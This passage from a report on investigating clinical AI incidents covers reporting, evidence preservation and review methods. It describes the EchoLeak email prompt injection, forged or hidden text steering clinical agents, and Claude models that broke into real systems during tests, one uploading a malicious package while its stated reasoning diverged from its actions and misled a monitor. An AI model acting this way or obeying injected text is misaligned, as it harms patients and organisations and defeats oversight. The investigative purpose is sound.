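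Reporting forms may not help people report AI failures. The FDA's list of public fields in MAUDE includes a device's expiry date and whether it is for single use, but has no field for AI and no separate one for the software version. In Britain, HSJ looked up 23 registered scribe suppliers on the Yellow Card site and found only three. The MHRA replied that people could use a different form for the other 20, and then added them all to the site. Before then, a GP who searched for a product between patients and couldn't find it might well have given up on reporting the problem.

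Harvey told HSJ that people underuse the scheme partly because they do not know about it, find reporting an effort or have no time. The doctor who signed the note also has a personal reason not to report the scribe's omission, because doing so would reveal that the doctor missed it. Contracts can also discourage reporting. According to Ratwani, suppliers of electronic records typically have clauses that leave the liability with the hospital, and something similar is happening with AI. If the hospital expects to take all the blame, it has less reason to draw attention to an error, and the vendor has less reason to look for one.

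### What patients learn

Patients in the US have a clearer right to be told about a data breach than about an error in a clinical note. After a breach, US rules require a letter telling patients what happened, what kinds of information were involved, how they can protect themselves and what the organisation is doing about it. The medical device rules require reports to manufacturers and regulators, but no letter to the patient. Other US duties to tell patients about an injury come from state laws and accreditation standards, which vary.

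In England, healthcare providers have a statutory duty of candour. After a serious enough incident, they must tell the patient, apologise and give a true account of all the facts they know. The duty does not mention AI, but a practice that knows its AI scribe left a patient's allergy out of her notes must tell her so. An account that mentioned only "an error in your notes" would be incomplete. Because the duty covers only known facts, a practice that never compares the note with the recording can honestly tell her that a doctor failed to record her allergy.

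A practice can name the scribe without appearing to shift the blame, or having to retract its explanation later, if it separates what it has established from what it is still checking. It could tell the woman that software drafted the note, that the draft left out her allergy, that the doctor signed it without noticing, and that the practice does not yet know why the software failed. She then has a reason to check her other notes and to ask her doctor to switch the scribe off next time.

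Telling patients would also bring in more reports, since they can use the Yellow Card scheme themselves. At present, many could not report an AI error that hurt them because, as Economou pointed out, they may not know that AI is influencing their care.

### A separate system or better forms

A separate reporting system for AI could accept events involving products that aren't medical devices, including scribes and general chatbots. It could also accept early warnings that fall below the usual threshold of injury. Economou's examples of these include made-up content, bias, disruption to staff's work and over-reliance on the tool. Pooling reports from many hospitals would also help, because an error that each hospital has seen only once may look like bad luck.

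The main objection to a separate reporting system is that people would have to know AI was involved before they could choose the right form. In the allergy case, the emergency nurse would report a drug reaction and the colleague a documentation error, and neither would think of the AI system. A separate system would also give busy staff another form to fill in, and could split the record of one event between two databases.

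Adding fields to the existing forms avoids most of these problems. Duke Health is adding a flag to its patient safety system for staff to mark incidents that involved an algorithm. It has also opened an inbox for AI problems that do not affect safety, and clinicians who understand AI help to review the reports. MedStar has a similar option, which Ratwani called "a weak solution" because staff often fail to connect an incident to AI. A flag would work better if it had a "don't know" option and if the records software filled in the other details automatically, such as whether an AI scribe drafted the note and which version. A reviewer could then find the connection even if the person reporting the incident had missed it.

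Better forms would still miss drift and other failures that only show up across many patients. To catch these, Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report to the FDA every three months if they have significantly updated the training data or the conditions of use have changed. They also suggest checking whether similar patients get similar results. But a manufacturer may not know that a hospital's patients have changed, so the hospital would have to supply some of the data. For products built on another company's language model, the FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility of monitoring that model as well as the finished product, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

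On balance, adding fields to incident forms is better suited to capturing individual events, and regular reports from manufacturers are better for finding gradual failures. Health systems could extend their own forms to scribes and chatbots without waiting for regulators to decide which of these products are devices. Britain already requires some of this manufacturer reporting. Manufacturers must tell the MHRA about a significant rise in the number or severity of incidents, including kinds they would not normally report. But the manufacturer sets the threshold in advance, based on the number of incidents it expects, and outsiders cannot judge whether that number is reasonable unless they know how often people use the product. Regulators could require suppliers to publish usage figures.

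## The evidence a review needs

After an incident, reviewers have to work out what happened, why, whom it affected and what should change, using only the evidence that still exists. In the case of the missing penicillin allergy, they could locate the error by comparing the audio, the transcript, the draft note and the signed note. If the woman mentions penicillin on the recording but the word is missing from the transcript, the speech recognition failed. If the transcript has the allergy but the draft does not, the language model dropped it while summarising. If the draft has it but the signed note does not, someone removed it before signing. If the clinic kept only the signed note, reviewers cannot tell which of these errors occurred, or whether she mentioned the allergy at all.

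### What to save in the first hours

Digital investigators normally collect the shortest-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) adapt this rule to AI in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. Their list starts with the working memory of the chips that run the model, which new data may overwrite within a single request. The context window is next. It is the full text the model receives, including its instructions and any documents the software has looked up, and it usually disappears when the request ends unless the software logs it. Logs, document collections and an agent's stored memory last longer, and the model and its training data last longest.

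Some of the most useful evidence exists only if the hospital switched on logging before the incident. The hospital should copy the rest quickly.

| Evidence | What it helps establish | What can destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as audio, scans and messages | Whether the system received correct information | Routine deletion, sometimes once the doctor signs |
| Outputs, including drafts | Where the error first appeared | The signed note replacing the draft |
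| Model and software versions, with settings | Which product failed, and which other patients it served | An update |
| System instructions | Whether the operator's own wording caused the fault | The vendor rewriting them |
| Retrieved documents | What the model read at the time | Someone correcting or replacing the source |
| Tool actions | What an agent changed, whatever it reported | A restart that clears temporary logs |
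| What the user saw and did | Whether the clinician had a fair chance to catch the error | A system that never stored the display, or the expiry of access logs |
| The final record | What the next clinician relied on | A correction that overwrites the original entry |

Whoever copies a file should note the time and compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A hash cannot show that the original file was accurate, and *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) warns that investigators must check the source separately. It also recommends keeping an agent's original tool calls and results in order, the identity of whoever made the request, and the links between reference numbers and records. If an agent's log cites "document 3", a reviewer needs to know which record that number referred to at the time. An AI-written summary of the incident should be labelled as AI-written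 so that nobody mistakes it for an original log.

### Stopping the harm without losing the evidence

The hospital's first duty is to protect other patients, but the obvious ways to do this can destroy evidence. Switching off an agent clears its working memory. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) identifies the session transcript, which records messages, reasoning and tool calls, as the richest source of evidence in the OpenClaw agent program. OpenClaw also writes some logs to a temporary folder, which many computers empty when they restart.

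An update can destroy more of the evidence. A vendor that hears about the missing allergy may rewrite the scribe's instructions the same afternoon. This helps the next patient, but the clinic may then be unable to test the version that failed. A librarian who corrects a false guideline also erases the text the agent read, unless the library keeps old versions.

The hospital can often isolate a system before switching it off. With an agent, it can withdraw permission to send messages or change records, copy the logs and memory, and then shut the agent down. With a scribe, doctors can stop using it while the vendor suspends deletion and saves the current version. If isolation would take too long and patients are in danger, the hospital should switch the system off and accept the loss of evidence. The hospital may also need to involve lawyers early, because US law generally requires an organisation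 to stop routine deletion once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit.

### Which evidence reveals which cause

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation and sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data and feedback, the training method, the standing instructions and the scaffolding, which is the software that connects the model to users and tools.
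- Contextual factors belong to the particular situation, such as an unclear task, a faulty or overly powerful tool, or false or hostile information.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures in handling the task. The agent may overlook something, misread it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly.

The Kenyan model that read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" made a cognitive error, specifically one of understanding, though the term does not imply a human-like mind. System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which come last in the chain. Suppose a clinic's inbox agent reads a forged letter and requests a wrong refill. The agent's cognitive error is treating the letter as an order from the doctor. The letter and the permission to request refills are contextual factors, and scaffolding that failed to screen outside text is a system factor. The clinic can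 fix the permission on its own but probably needs the vendor to fix the scaffolding.

Ezell and colleagues also name three kinds of information and match them to the causes they can reveal.

| Kind of information | Contents | Causes it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Standing instructions and scaffolding logs | System factors |
| Activity logs | Users' requests and outside information | Contextual factors |
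| Activity logs | The model's reasoning, responses and actions, with times and identifiers | All three |
| System documentation and access | Design documents, change logs and code | System factors |
| System documentation and access | Settings, and access to the same version | All three, mainly through reruns |
| Tool information | Each tool's version, permissions, condition and errors | Contextual factors |

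The matching is slightly too simple, because a reviewer can find a cognitive error only by comparing pieces of evidence. If a log shows that the agent requested 50 mg, the reviewer also needs the letter, which said 15 mg, to see that the request was a mistake.

EchoLeak was a flaw that let hidden text in an email extract data through Microsoft's Copilot. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the scaffolding had let a malicious email through, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a legitimate request or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed the activity logs, the model's reasoning and Microsoft's documents on its defences. EchoLeak is their only worked case, and they did not test whether investigators who use the framework find causes more reliably.

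### What the report form should record

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a list of fields for reports on any kind of clinical AI. The fields cover the product and version, the intended use, the clinical setting, the state of the input, the output and its uncertainty, and how the user responded. They also cover what was done to the patient as a result, how severe the event was, which group of patients it affected, what staff corrected, and whether the event has happened before. Where possible, the report also gives the number of patients exposed, so that someone can calculate a rate.

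These fields cover all five stages from the weakness to the patient's harm. Ezell and colleagues' list has far more detail about the AI system but little about clinicians or patients. In the missing allergy case, Sebin and Karaman Sebin's form would record the signed note, the amoxicillin and the reaction. It has no specific field for the scribe's standing instructions, which might have included one to keep notes short. A hospital needs both lists, but a busy nurse should not have to fill in the technical fields. The records software can supply versions and times, and the vendor can supply the rest.

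*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts, suggests further fields for attacks on agents. These fields record every change to the agent's memory, who delegated each task, whose identity the agent used for each tool call, and which tools it could have used and which it did. The paper also distinguishes the independence that designers intended from the independence the agent had in practice. A refill agent may be designed to require a doctor's approval, but if the doctor approves 80 refills in two minutes, the agent is in effect acting alone.

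### Reproducing output that varies

Reviewers will want to run the system again and see whether the fault returns. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same recording can produce a complete note on one run and omit the allergy on the next. Suppose the fault appears in a share *p* of runs. The chance that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, that figure must fall to 0.05, which gives

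*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

rounded up to a whole number.

| Share of runs with the fault | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same calculation limits what a clean result can prove. If *n* runs produce no failure, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 149 clean runs, the fault could still occur in up to about one run in 50. One failure in 149 runs also gives only a rough estimate, compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.02% to 3.7%.

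Both results assume that the runs are independent. If an engineer has turned the randomness off, or the software returns a saved answer, 149 runs may amount to one run copied 149 times. Even independent runs of one recording measure only how often the scribe fails on that conversation, so the clinic would have to test many different conversations to learn how often it leaves out allergies in general.

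The runs must also reproduce the original conditions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list what can change the result, including the model version, the settings, the retrieved documents, the state of the tools and how the provider routes requests between models. If the vendor has replaced the model, 149 good notes are evidence only about the new one. A failure in a rerun shows that the system can make this error, but not why it made the error in the consulting room.

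### What a model's stated reasoning can prove

Many agents write out reasoning before they act, and a review can go wrong by taking that reasoning at face value, whether it incriminates the agent or excuses it. One example comes from four incidents outside healthcare in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), suggested that the models had mistaken real targets for part of a simulation, because their reasoning repeatedly described the situation as a simulation. In a September 2026 assessment, the company withdrew that claim as too strong.

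Much of the new evidence concerned Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reasoned that it was dealing with real systems for about 1% of its actions.

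The investigators also reran the model from chosen points with altered evidence. When they added signs of a real system at one point, the share of runs whose reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share that took the harmful step stayed at about 45%. This is good evidence that the model's stated belief was not causing its behavior. Only an unambiguous message that the target was live stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route.

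Asking the model afterwards was no more reliable. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question was described as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. A doctor who asks an AI scribe why it left out an allergy will get newly generated text, which may sound sensible but have nothing to do with the cause of the omission.

Stated reasoning is still worth keeping. If it quotes a dose that appears only in the forged letter, the model had received the letter's contents by then. It can also help reviewers choose what to change in a rerun. But a mention of the letter does not prove that it determined the refill, and the letter may have had an effect even if the reasoning never mentions it. Software that reads the reasoning can also be misled. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude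 that nothing real was at stake.

The assessment also shows the value of keeping logs and searching them more than once. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some with internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation group. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Because Anthropic was investigating its own products, METR's separate inquiry will be an important check.

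### Why the evidence is often missing

AI scribe recordings are often not kept long enough for a review. UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days, according to Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*, while Microsoft keeps them for up to 90 days in its Dragon Copilot scribe. Other hospitals delete transcripts as soon as the note is final, mainly because they fear malpractice claims, according to IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog summary of an article in the New England Journal of Medicine. The man who received 50 mg of prednisolone instead of 15 reached hospital after three weeks. Under a 14-day limit, the recording of the doctor saying "fifteen" would have been deleted about a week before then.

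Keeping transcripts carries some legal risk. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* points out that lawyers could ask for a transcript in a malpractice case, and *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* warns of legal exposure when the transcript differs from the signed note. But a transcript can also clear a doctor. Gerke and Simon (2025) point out in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences* that if the recording is destroyed before anyone has properly validated the transcript, physicians have to rely on memory and may be unable to identify errors.

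*Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping audio under restricted access until the clinician has validated the transcript, or for a short fixed period. The first option would not have helped in either invented case if the doctor's hurried signature had counted as validation. A fixed period is better, though a longer one leaves more data exposed to theft. The weakness that HiddenLayer found in a scribe could have exposed two weeks of transcripts, and keeping them for ninety days would have put roughly six times as many at risk.

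Vendors also change models without notice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated record of the exact model, settings and retrieved documents behind an output. No standard method exists yet. A version number on each note would help in the meantime, although the hospital would have to trust the vendor's label.

Trade secrecy limits what each party can examine. A hospital can usually examine its own logs but not the model. A scribe company that rents its model from a larger developer may face the same limit, and a regulator may start with only the harmful output. Only the developer can search the training data for poisoned examples. Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators secure access, on the developer's premises if necessary, so they can test a model without taking a copy.

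Keeping complete logs puts patients' privacy at risk, because a full record of an agent's work contains their letters, messages and diagnoses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that attackers can sometimes re-identify people even after their names are removed. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish what an organisation should store from what it should disclose. A hospital could store the full log securely and send the regulator only the relevant extract.

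Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU's AI Act will require the logs of those systems to be kept for at least six months. Abtahi estimated that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect data poisoning, so logs kept only for the minimum period could be deleted before anyone detected it.

Some chat tools leave the hospital with no record. If a nurse uses a personal account to ask a free chatbot about a dose, the only copies are in that account and on the company's servers. According to Microsoft, an organisation using an approved tool can set how long to keep prompts and answers, and can place a hold on them for an investigation. But it can also set the retention period too short. In July 2026 the University of Manchester began automatically deleting every Copilot conversation older than 30 days (*Copilot chats and Teams meeting recaps to expire after 30 days*, 2026).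 A 30-day limit is reasonable for a university, but on a ward it could erase a doctor's question about a drug before the harm appeared.

### Contract terms that would help

Much of this evidence sits on the vendor's computers, and the licence may decide how long it stays there, as Goodwin's *AI Transcription Tools Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026) points out that a single scribe can create audio, transcripts, summaries, drafts and system logs, each with its own risks. A contract that mentions only "the note" leaves the others unsettled. A hospital could ask for the following terms:

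- Retention: the vendor keeps each kind of record for a stated period, such as 90 days for audio, and then deletes it.
- Hold: when the hospital reports an incident, the vendor stops deletion within hours and saves the current version before changing anything.
- Versions: every output carries an identifier that covers the model, instructions and filters, and the vendor announces changes in advance.
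- Export: the hospital can obtain logs in a readable form, with times, users and links to records intact.
- Reruns: the vendor keeps replaced versions for a set time and runs the hospital's saved inputs on them, or lets an independent investigator do so in confidence.
- Suppliers: the vendor secures the same rights from the company that provides its model.

The last two will be the hardest to get. Old models cost money to keep, and a small scribe company has little influence over the developer whose model it rents. If the vendor can't promise reruns, saved inputs and outputs become more important, because they may be all a reviewer has.

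The hospital also has to decide where to store what it receives. Alaap Shah, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, recommends putting clinician-reviewed content in the medical record, keeping drafts under a retention policy, and storing system logs in a separate technical file. This keeps the record readable for the next doctor. But the reviewer will need to match the technical file to the note, so both should carry the same visit number.

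## How a review establishes what happened and why

Once a hospital has saved the recordings, versions and logs, its reviewers need a method for drawing conclusions from them. Hospitals already investigate falls, medication errors and operations on the wrong patient, using methods adapted from aviation, manufacturing and other industries. These methods are good at finding the working conditions that contributed to an AI incident, but reviewers also have to establish whether a specific output changed a patient's care.

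### Root cause analysis and RCA2

Root cause analysis works backwards from an injury or near miss to the conditions that led to it. *Strategies and Approaches for Investigating Patient Safety Events* (Shaikh, 2022) describes the usual steps. A team defines the problem, brainstorms possible causes, works out how causes and effects connect, and designs one or more solutions. Many teams draw a fishbone diagram to sort the possible causes into categories.

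In the case of the missing penicillin allergy, the team would ask why the woman received amoxicillin and find that her note listed no allergy. It would then ask why the note was wrong and find that the AI scribe had left the allergy out of the draft and the doctor had signed it. If the team stopped there, it would probably blame the doctor, but further questions might show that the clinic allowed two minutes for checking each note and bought the scribe without testing it. The method has no firm rule about where to stop, and the term "root cause" implies a single origin, which many incidents do not have.

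In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, has required root cause analysis after serious incidents since 1997. *The Evolution of Root Cause Analysis* (Behrhorst, Gale and Van, 2025) reports that many hospitals came to treat it as paperwork for accreditation. Hospitals often conducted the analysis in private, so patients and front-line staff did not learn how the review team reached its findings, and staff feared for their jobs.

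In 2015, the National Patient Safety Foundation introduced a revised form of root cause analysis called RCA2 (root cause analysis and action). Hospitals using RCA2 choose which events to investigate by risk, considering how severe the danger is, how likely the event is to recur and how much it affects the organisation. They can therefore investigate a near miss, or several similar events together. A small independent team investigates and must both identify causes and propose lasting changes.

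Choosing which incidents to review by risk suits AI, because a near miss with an AI scribe in one clinic may reveal a fault that also affects many others. Shaikh considers root cause analysis more effective when the team comes from the area where the event happened, while Behrhorst and colleagues favour an independent team because it reduces bias. A hospital can combine these approaches by having outsiders reach the conclusions and local staff explain how the work is done in practice.

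### The systems approach in the NHS

The NHS in England has moved further from the idea of a root cause. Its Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) replaced rules that required an investigation of every serious incident. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), England's national safety investigator, lists the framework's four principles in *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*: compassionate involvement of the people affected, a range of system-based methods, a proportionate response, and oversight that focuses on improvement.

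The framework encourages investigators to use SEIPS, the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety, which divides a workplace into six elements. For the missing allergy, they might find a contributing factor in each element. A contributing factor is a condition that made the incident more likely or worse but was not its only cause.

| SEIPS element | Possible contributing factor |
|---|---|
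| Person(s) | The doctor has come to trust the scribe after months of good notes |
| Tasks | Checking a note means remembering what the software left out |
| Tools and technology | The scribe does not compare its draft with the recorded allergies |
| Internal environment | Noise from the corridor makes the recording unclear |
| Organisation | The clinic schedules no time for checking |
| External environment | National bodies have not settled how to test scribes |

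The explanation lies in how the elements affect one another. More time would help little if the doctor had no way to see what the scribe had omitted, and neither would an on-screen warning if the next patient was already waiting. HSSIB found that inexperienced investigators often sort factors into separate "buckets" without examining the connections. This finding comes from interviews with HSSIB's own investigators and teachers, who see many NHS reports but also teach the methods they recommend. By July 2025, 21,952 NHS staff had enrolled on HSSIB's introductory course and 6,598 had completed every module.

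Another technique, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is designed to show such connections. According to Fassam's *The investigator's toolkit*, it maps each task's inputs, outputs, preconditions, controls, time and resources. On this map, "sign the note" would depend on time to read it, and "prescribe an antibiotic" would depend on the signed note. An investigator could see that any error in the first task would carry over to the second.

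Evidence on whether the new approach produces better investigations is limited. Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, compared reports from one large mental health trust in England. They chose seven root cause analyses at random from 28 completed in the year to January 2023, and used all seven systems-based reports from the year to January 2025. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on eight measures.

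| Measure | Root cause analysis | Systems-based |
|---|---|---|
| Involves the people affected | 0.86 | 2.00 |
| Uses a systems approach | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Makes evidence-based recommendations focused on the system | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Treats human error as a symptom of a wider problem | 0.86 | 1.43 |
| Avoids blaming language | 0.86 | 1.57 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the last two could be due to chance. The newer reports also contained more recommendations, about 135 compared with 57, but 89% of these were of the weakest kind, up from 82% before.

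The comparison is not entirely fair to root cause analysis, because the scoring tool was designed for systems-based reports. The events also differed, as all seven of the newer investigations concerned homicides or non-accidental deaths, while the older ones included a medication error and an act of aggression. The study is reasonable evidence that investigators at this trust changed how they worked and involved families more, but it did not measure whether patients became safer.

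### A method for health IT incidents

SEIPS treats software as one element among six. Jabin (2026), in *A qualitative, multi-framework methodology for analysing health information technology–related patient safety incidents*, goes into more detail about the technology. The method works on collections of incident reports and has six stages:

1. Gather reports, with interviews where possible.
2. Identify those in which technology played a part.
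3. Classify each by type, contributing factors and outcome.
4. Combine these results with a map of the clinical workflow and with themes that recur across the reports.
5. Assess the consequences.
6. Turn the findings into measures that prevent or limit future incidents.

In the second stage, analysts search for keywords and then read the reports, because staff often describe a computer problem without using a technical word. Reading the reports would help with AI scribes, whose errors can look like ordinary documentation mistakes. A second analyst typically checks 15% to 25% of the classifications. Analysts may assign several contributing factors to one incident, so they don't have to attribute it to the software or the doctor alone.

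In the fifth stage, Jabin separates severity from scale. An AI scribe that omits a penicillin allergy may cause a life-threatening reaction in one patient, while an appointment system that fails for a morning may inconvenience thousands of people. A single "high, medium or low" rating would hide this difference. A fault in a shared AI model can be both severe and widespread, so reviewers should record the worst plausible injury separately from the number of patients exposed.

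The method draws on Jabin's earlier studies of imaging, prescribing and software updates, but the paper does not test whether it finds causes more reliably than other methods. Jabin acknowledges that retrospective reports cannot establish causes with certainty and that many incidents are never reported. The method is therefore better at showing how failures happen than how often they do. In one review of hospital records that Jabin cites, 23.6% of admissions included an adverse event, far more than voluntary reporting usually reveals.

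### Six questions about an AI output

Reviewers can work through six questions, in order, to establish whether an AI output harmed a patient. The first four are about the path from the software to the patient, and the last two are about matters beyond that patient.

1. **Was the output wrong?** Reviewers can compare a note with the recording, or have radiologists reread a scan without knowing what happened to the patient. A clear recording can make the answer nearly certain. For a risk score, one case rarely settles it, so reviewers have to check the inputs and the score's performance across many patients.
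2. **Did anyone see it?** Access logs show who opened a note or an alert, but not what they read. Prompt interviews and a copy of the screen help. If an agent acted alone, reviewers trace which other system received the output. If the failure was a missing alert, there was nothing to see, and they look for other signs that staff could have noticed.
3. **Did they act on it?** The best evidence is a decision that changed after the output appeared, or a detail that could have come only from the output. In the invented prednisolone case, the doctor said 15 mg, the scribe wrote 50 and the colleague prescribed 50, so the link is strong. It is weaker if the clinician had already planned the same treatment, as in some of the Kenyan visits where the model endorsed an existing mistake.
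4. **Would the outcome have differed without it?** Clinicians examine the timing, the biological mechanism and other explanations. They should first judge the case separately, so that one confident colleague does not decide for everyone. The answer is often no firmer than "probably".
5. **Who else was affected?** The hospital searches for other patients who received the same faulty output, which is called a look-back. The result is only as complete as the stored records.
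6. **Could it happen elsewhere?** The vendor identifies other customers with the same version and settings, and they test the input that failed. As with any rerun, clean tests only limit how common the fault can be.

If nobody saw the output and no system used it, it did not harm this patient. The reviewers still need to answer the last two questions, because the next clinician might rely on the same error.

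The fourth question is the hardest, partly because "without it" can mean without the omission or without the scribe. If the scribe had recorded the penicillin allergy, the colleague would almost certainly have chosen another antibiotic, so the omission very probably caused the reaction. That is relevant to what the woman should be told. If the clinic had never bought the scribe, the doctor would have typed the note in a hurry and might have left out the allergy too. This second comparison is relevant to whether the clinic should use scribes at all, which can't be decided from one case.

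For the man who took 50 mg of prednisolone, reviewers would compare his blood sugar before and after the prescription and check for an infection, which can also raise it. They would also consider that the correct dose, 15 mg, might have raised his blood sugar too, though probably less. They might reasonably conclude that the wrong dose contributed to his admission but be unable to tell whether he would have avoided hospital on the right one.

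To tell whether a software error caused an injury, reviewers have to ask what a correct output would have changed. This seems to conflict with NHS practice, because the scoring tool that Challinor and colleagues used gives credit to reports that avoid counterfactual reasoning. There is good reason to avoid statements such as "the doctor should have listened to the recording", which describe something the doctor did not do and do not explain why signing the note seemed reasonable. But reviewers can ask how a correct output would have changed events without judging the doctor with hindsight.

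### A worked look-back

A hypothetical hospital uses a deterioration score, which alerts nurses when a patient's pulse, breathing and blood tests suggest the patient is getting worse. The score flagged about 6% of admissions before an update, but only 4% afterwards (480 of the next 12,000).

The fall in flagged admissions could be harmless, since the patients might be healthier or the update might have removed false alarms. The hospital therefore runs the old version on the stored inputs from the same 12,000 admissions. It flags 720 of them, so the change came from the software rather than the mix of patients.

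| | New version flagged | New version did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 420 | 300 | 720 |
| Old version does not flag | 60 | 11,220 | 11,280 |
| Total | 480 | 11,520 | 12,000 |

The update removed alerts for 300 patients and added alerts for 60 others, so the total fell by 240, from 720 to 480. The look-back has to start with all 300 patients who lost an alert, because the added alerts did not help them. A search for only 240 patients would leave out 60 people, any of whom might have been injured.

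The other groups need different checks. Both versions flagged 420 patients, but the new version may have flagged some of them hours later, and the look-back should include anyone whose alert was delayed. The 60 patients flagged only by the new version may have had unnecessary tests or received help sooner. Neither version flagged the remaining 11,220, so if some of them deteriorated, that is a limitation of the score, not an effect of the update.

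The rerun is most reliable for the 300 patients who received no alert, because their stored measurements do not reflect treatment that an alert prompted. The hospital must give the old version only the information that was available at the time. If a blood test was taken at noon but its result reached the system at three, a rerun that uses the result from noon onward will make the old version look faster than it was.

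A missed alert is not yet an injury. Reviewers now read the 300 charts, with these invented results:

| Finding | Patients |
|---|---|
| The new version missed an alert that the old one would have given | 300 |
| The patient deteriorated | 50 |
| Staff responded later than they probably would have with the alert | 19 |
| The patient was harmed | 7 |
| An earlier response would probably have prevented or reduced the harm | 4 |

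For 250 patients, the old alert would have been a false alarm. Another 31 were near misses, because nurses noticed them in time by ordinary observation. Seven patients were harmed after a delay. The reviewers think four of them would probably have done better with an alert, and cannot tell for the other three. The update therefore probably harmed some patients, but far fewer than 300.

The figure of four depends on the reviewers' judgement. Reviewers who know that a patient died tend to find the warning signs obvious, so the hospital should have two clinicians read each chart independently. It should also mix in charts of patients who did get alerts, without telling the reviewers which are which.

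The hospital could also compare the 300 patients with 300 similar patients who received alerts before the update. Suppose 30 of the 300 went to intensive care unexpectedly, compared with 18 in the earlier group. The difference is 12 patients, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about one fewer to 25 more. This comparison can detect harm that no single chart reveals, but it cannot identify which patients were harmed, so the hospital needs the chart review to decide whom to contact and what to tell them.

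A real look-back in London has a similar structure, although a laboratory error caused the incident, not AI. James Titcombe, chief executive of Patient Safety Watch, describes how South West London Pathology issued more than 4,200 incorrect bowel cancer screening results between December 2025 and March 2026. A faulty unit conversion made the results about five times too high. Up to 1,326 patients may have had unnecessary urgent referrals and invasive tests, such as colonoscopies, but Titcombe says the error is not believed to have led to any missed cancers. Only a review of individual patients can show who was injured. By June 2026, 17 organisations were taking part in that review, with findings due later in the year.

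### Who should take part

A review of an AI incident needs clinicians who know the disease and clinicians who use the tool. A cardiologist can judge whether earlier treatment would have helped, and a ward nurse can explain that everyone silences the alert because it sounds forty times a shift. The review also needs someone who understands the data well enough to notice errors, such as an incorrect number of charts.

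Security staff should join the review at the start, even if an attack seems unlikely. A forged letter and a mistyped one can lead to the same wrong dose, and the security team knows how to tell them apart without damaging the logs. The vendor has to supply evidence, including versions, settings and test results, and should correct factual errors. The hospital should keep control of the conclusions because the vendor has an interest in them.

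Patients and families are witnesses as well as the people harmed. If the clinic has deleted the recording, the woman with the penicillin allergy may be the only person who remembers that she told the doctor about it. Involving people properly takes time, and HSSIB found that NHS investigators under pressure still relied on written statements when they should have talked to people. A written statement is a poor way to find out what a doctor saw on a screen, because the doctor cannot know which details matter to the investigator.

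Incidents that involve several organisations are harder to review. The clinic that used the scribe, the hospital that treated the reaction and the company that made the software each hold part of the evidence. HSSIB reports that investigations often cover only one part of a patient's care because a single organisation struggles to coordinate an investigation across the others.

### When security and safety inquiries conflict

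If an attacker may be involved, a hospital can end up with two inquiries into the same event. Security investigators try to remove the attacker, close the weakness and perhaps support a prosecution, while patient safety investigators try to understand the harm and prevent more of it. Both groups need much of the same evidence but have different reasons to share or withhold it.

Suppose hidden text in a referral letter made a summarising tool leave out diagnoses. The security team may want to tell as few people as possible until the vendor has fixed the tool, while the safety team wants to warn other hospitals that day and contact patients whose summaries may be incomplete. The hospital can usually do both by describing the danger without explaining how the attack works. It can tell other hospitals to stop relying on summaries of outside letters, and tell patients that a doctor is rechecking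 their records. The hospital can reasonably keep the attack text secret, provided this does not delay a patient's treatment.

Security and safety inquiries are hard to reconcile on blame. A security inquiry may have to establish which employee opened a malicious file or pasted records into a chatbot, and the hospital may discipline that person. A safety inquiry depends on the same employee explaining frankly why they did it, for example because the approved tool was too slow to use. If the safety team passes on what the employee said, staff will probably be less frank in later inquiries.

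The two teams can share a factual timeline and the logs but should hold separate interviews. Before each interview, the interviewer should tell the employee who will see the answers. By law, evidence from HSSIB's investigations must stay within HSSIB and is not admissible in regulatory or legal proceedings, a protection known as safe space or protected disclosure. That protection covers HSSIB's investigations, so a hospital running its own review should take legal advice before it promises staff confidentiality.

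### HSSIB's inquiry into AI scribes

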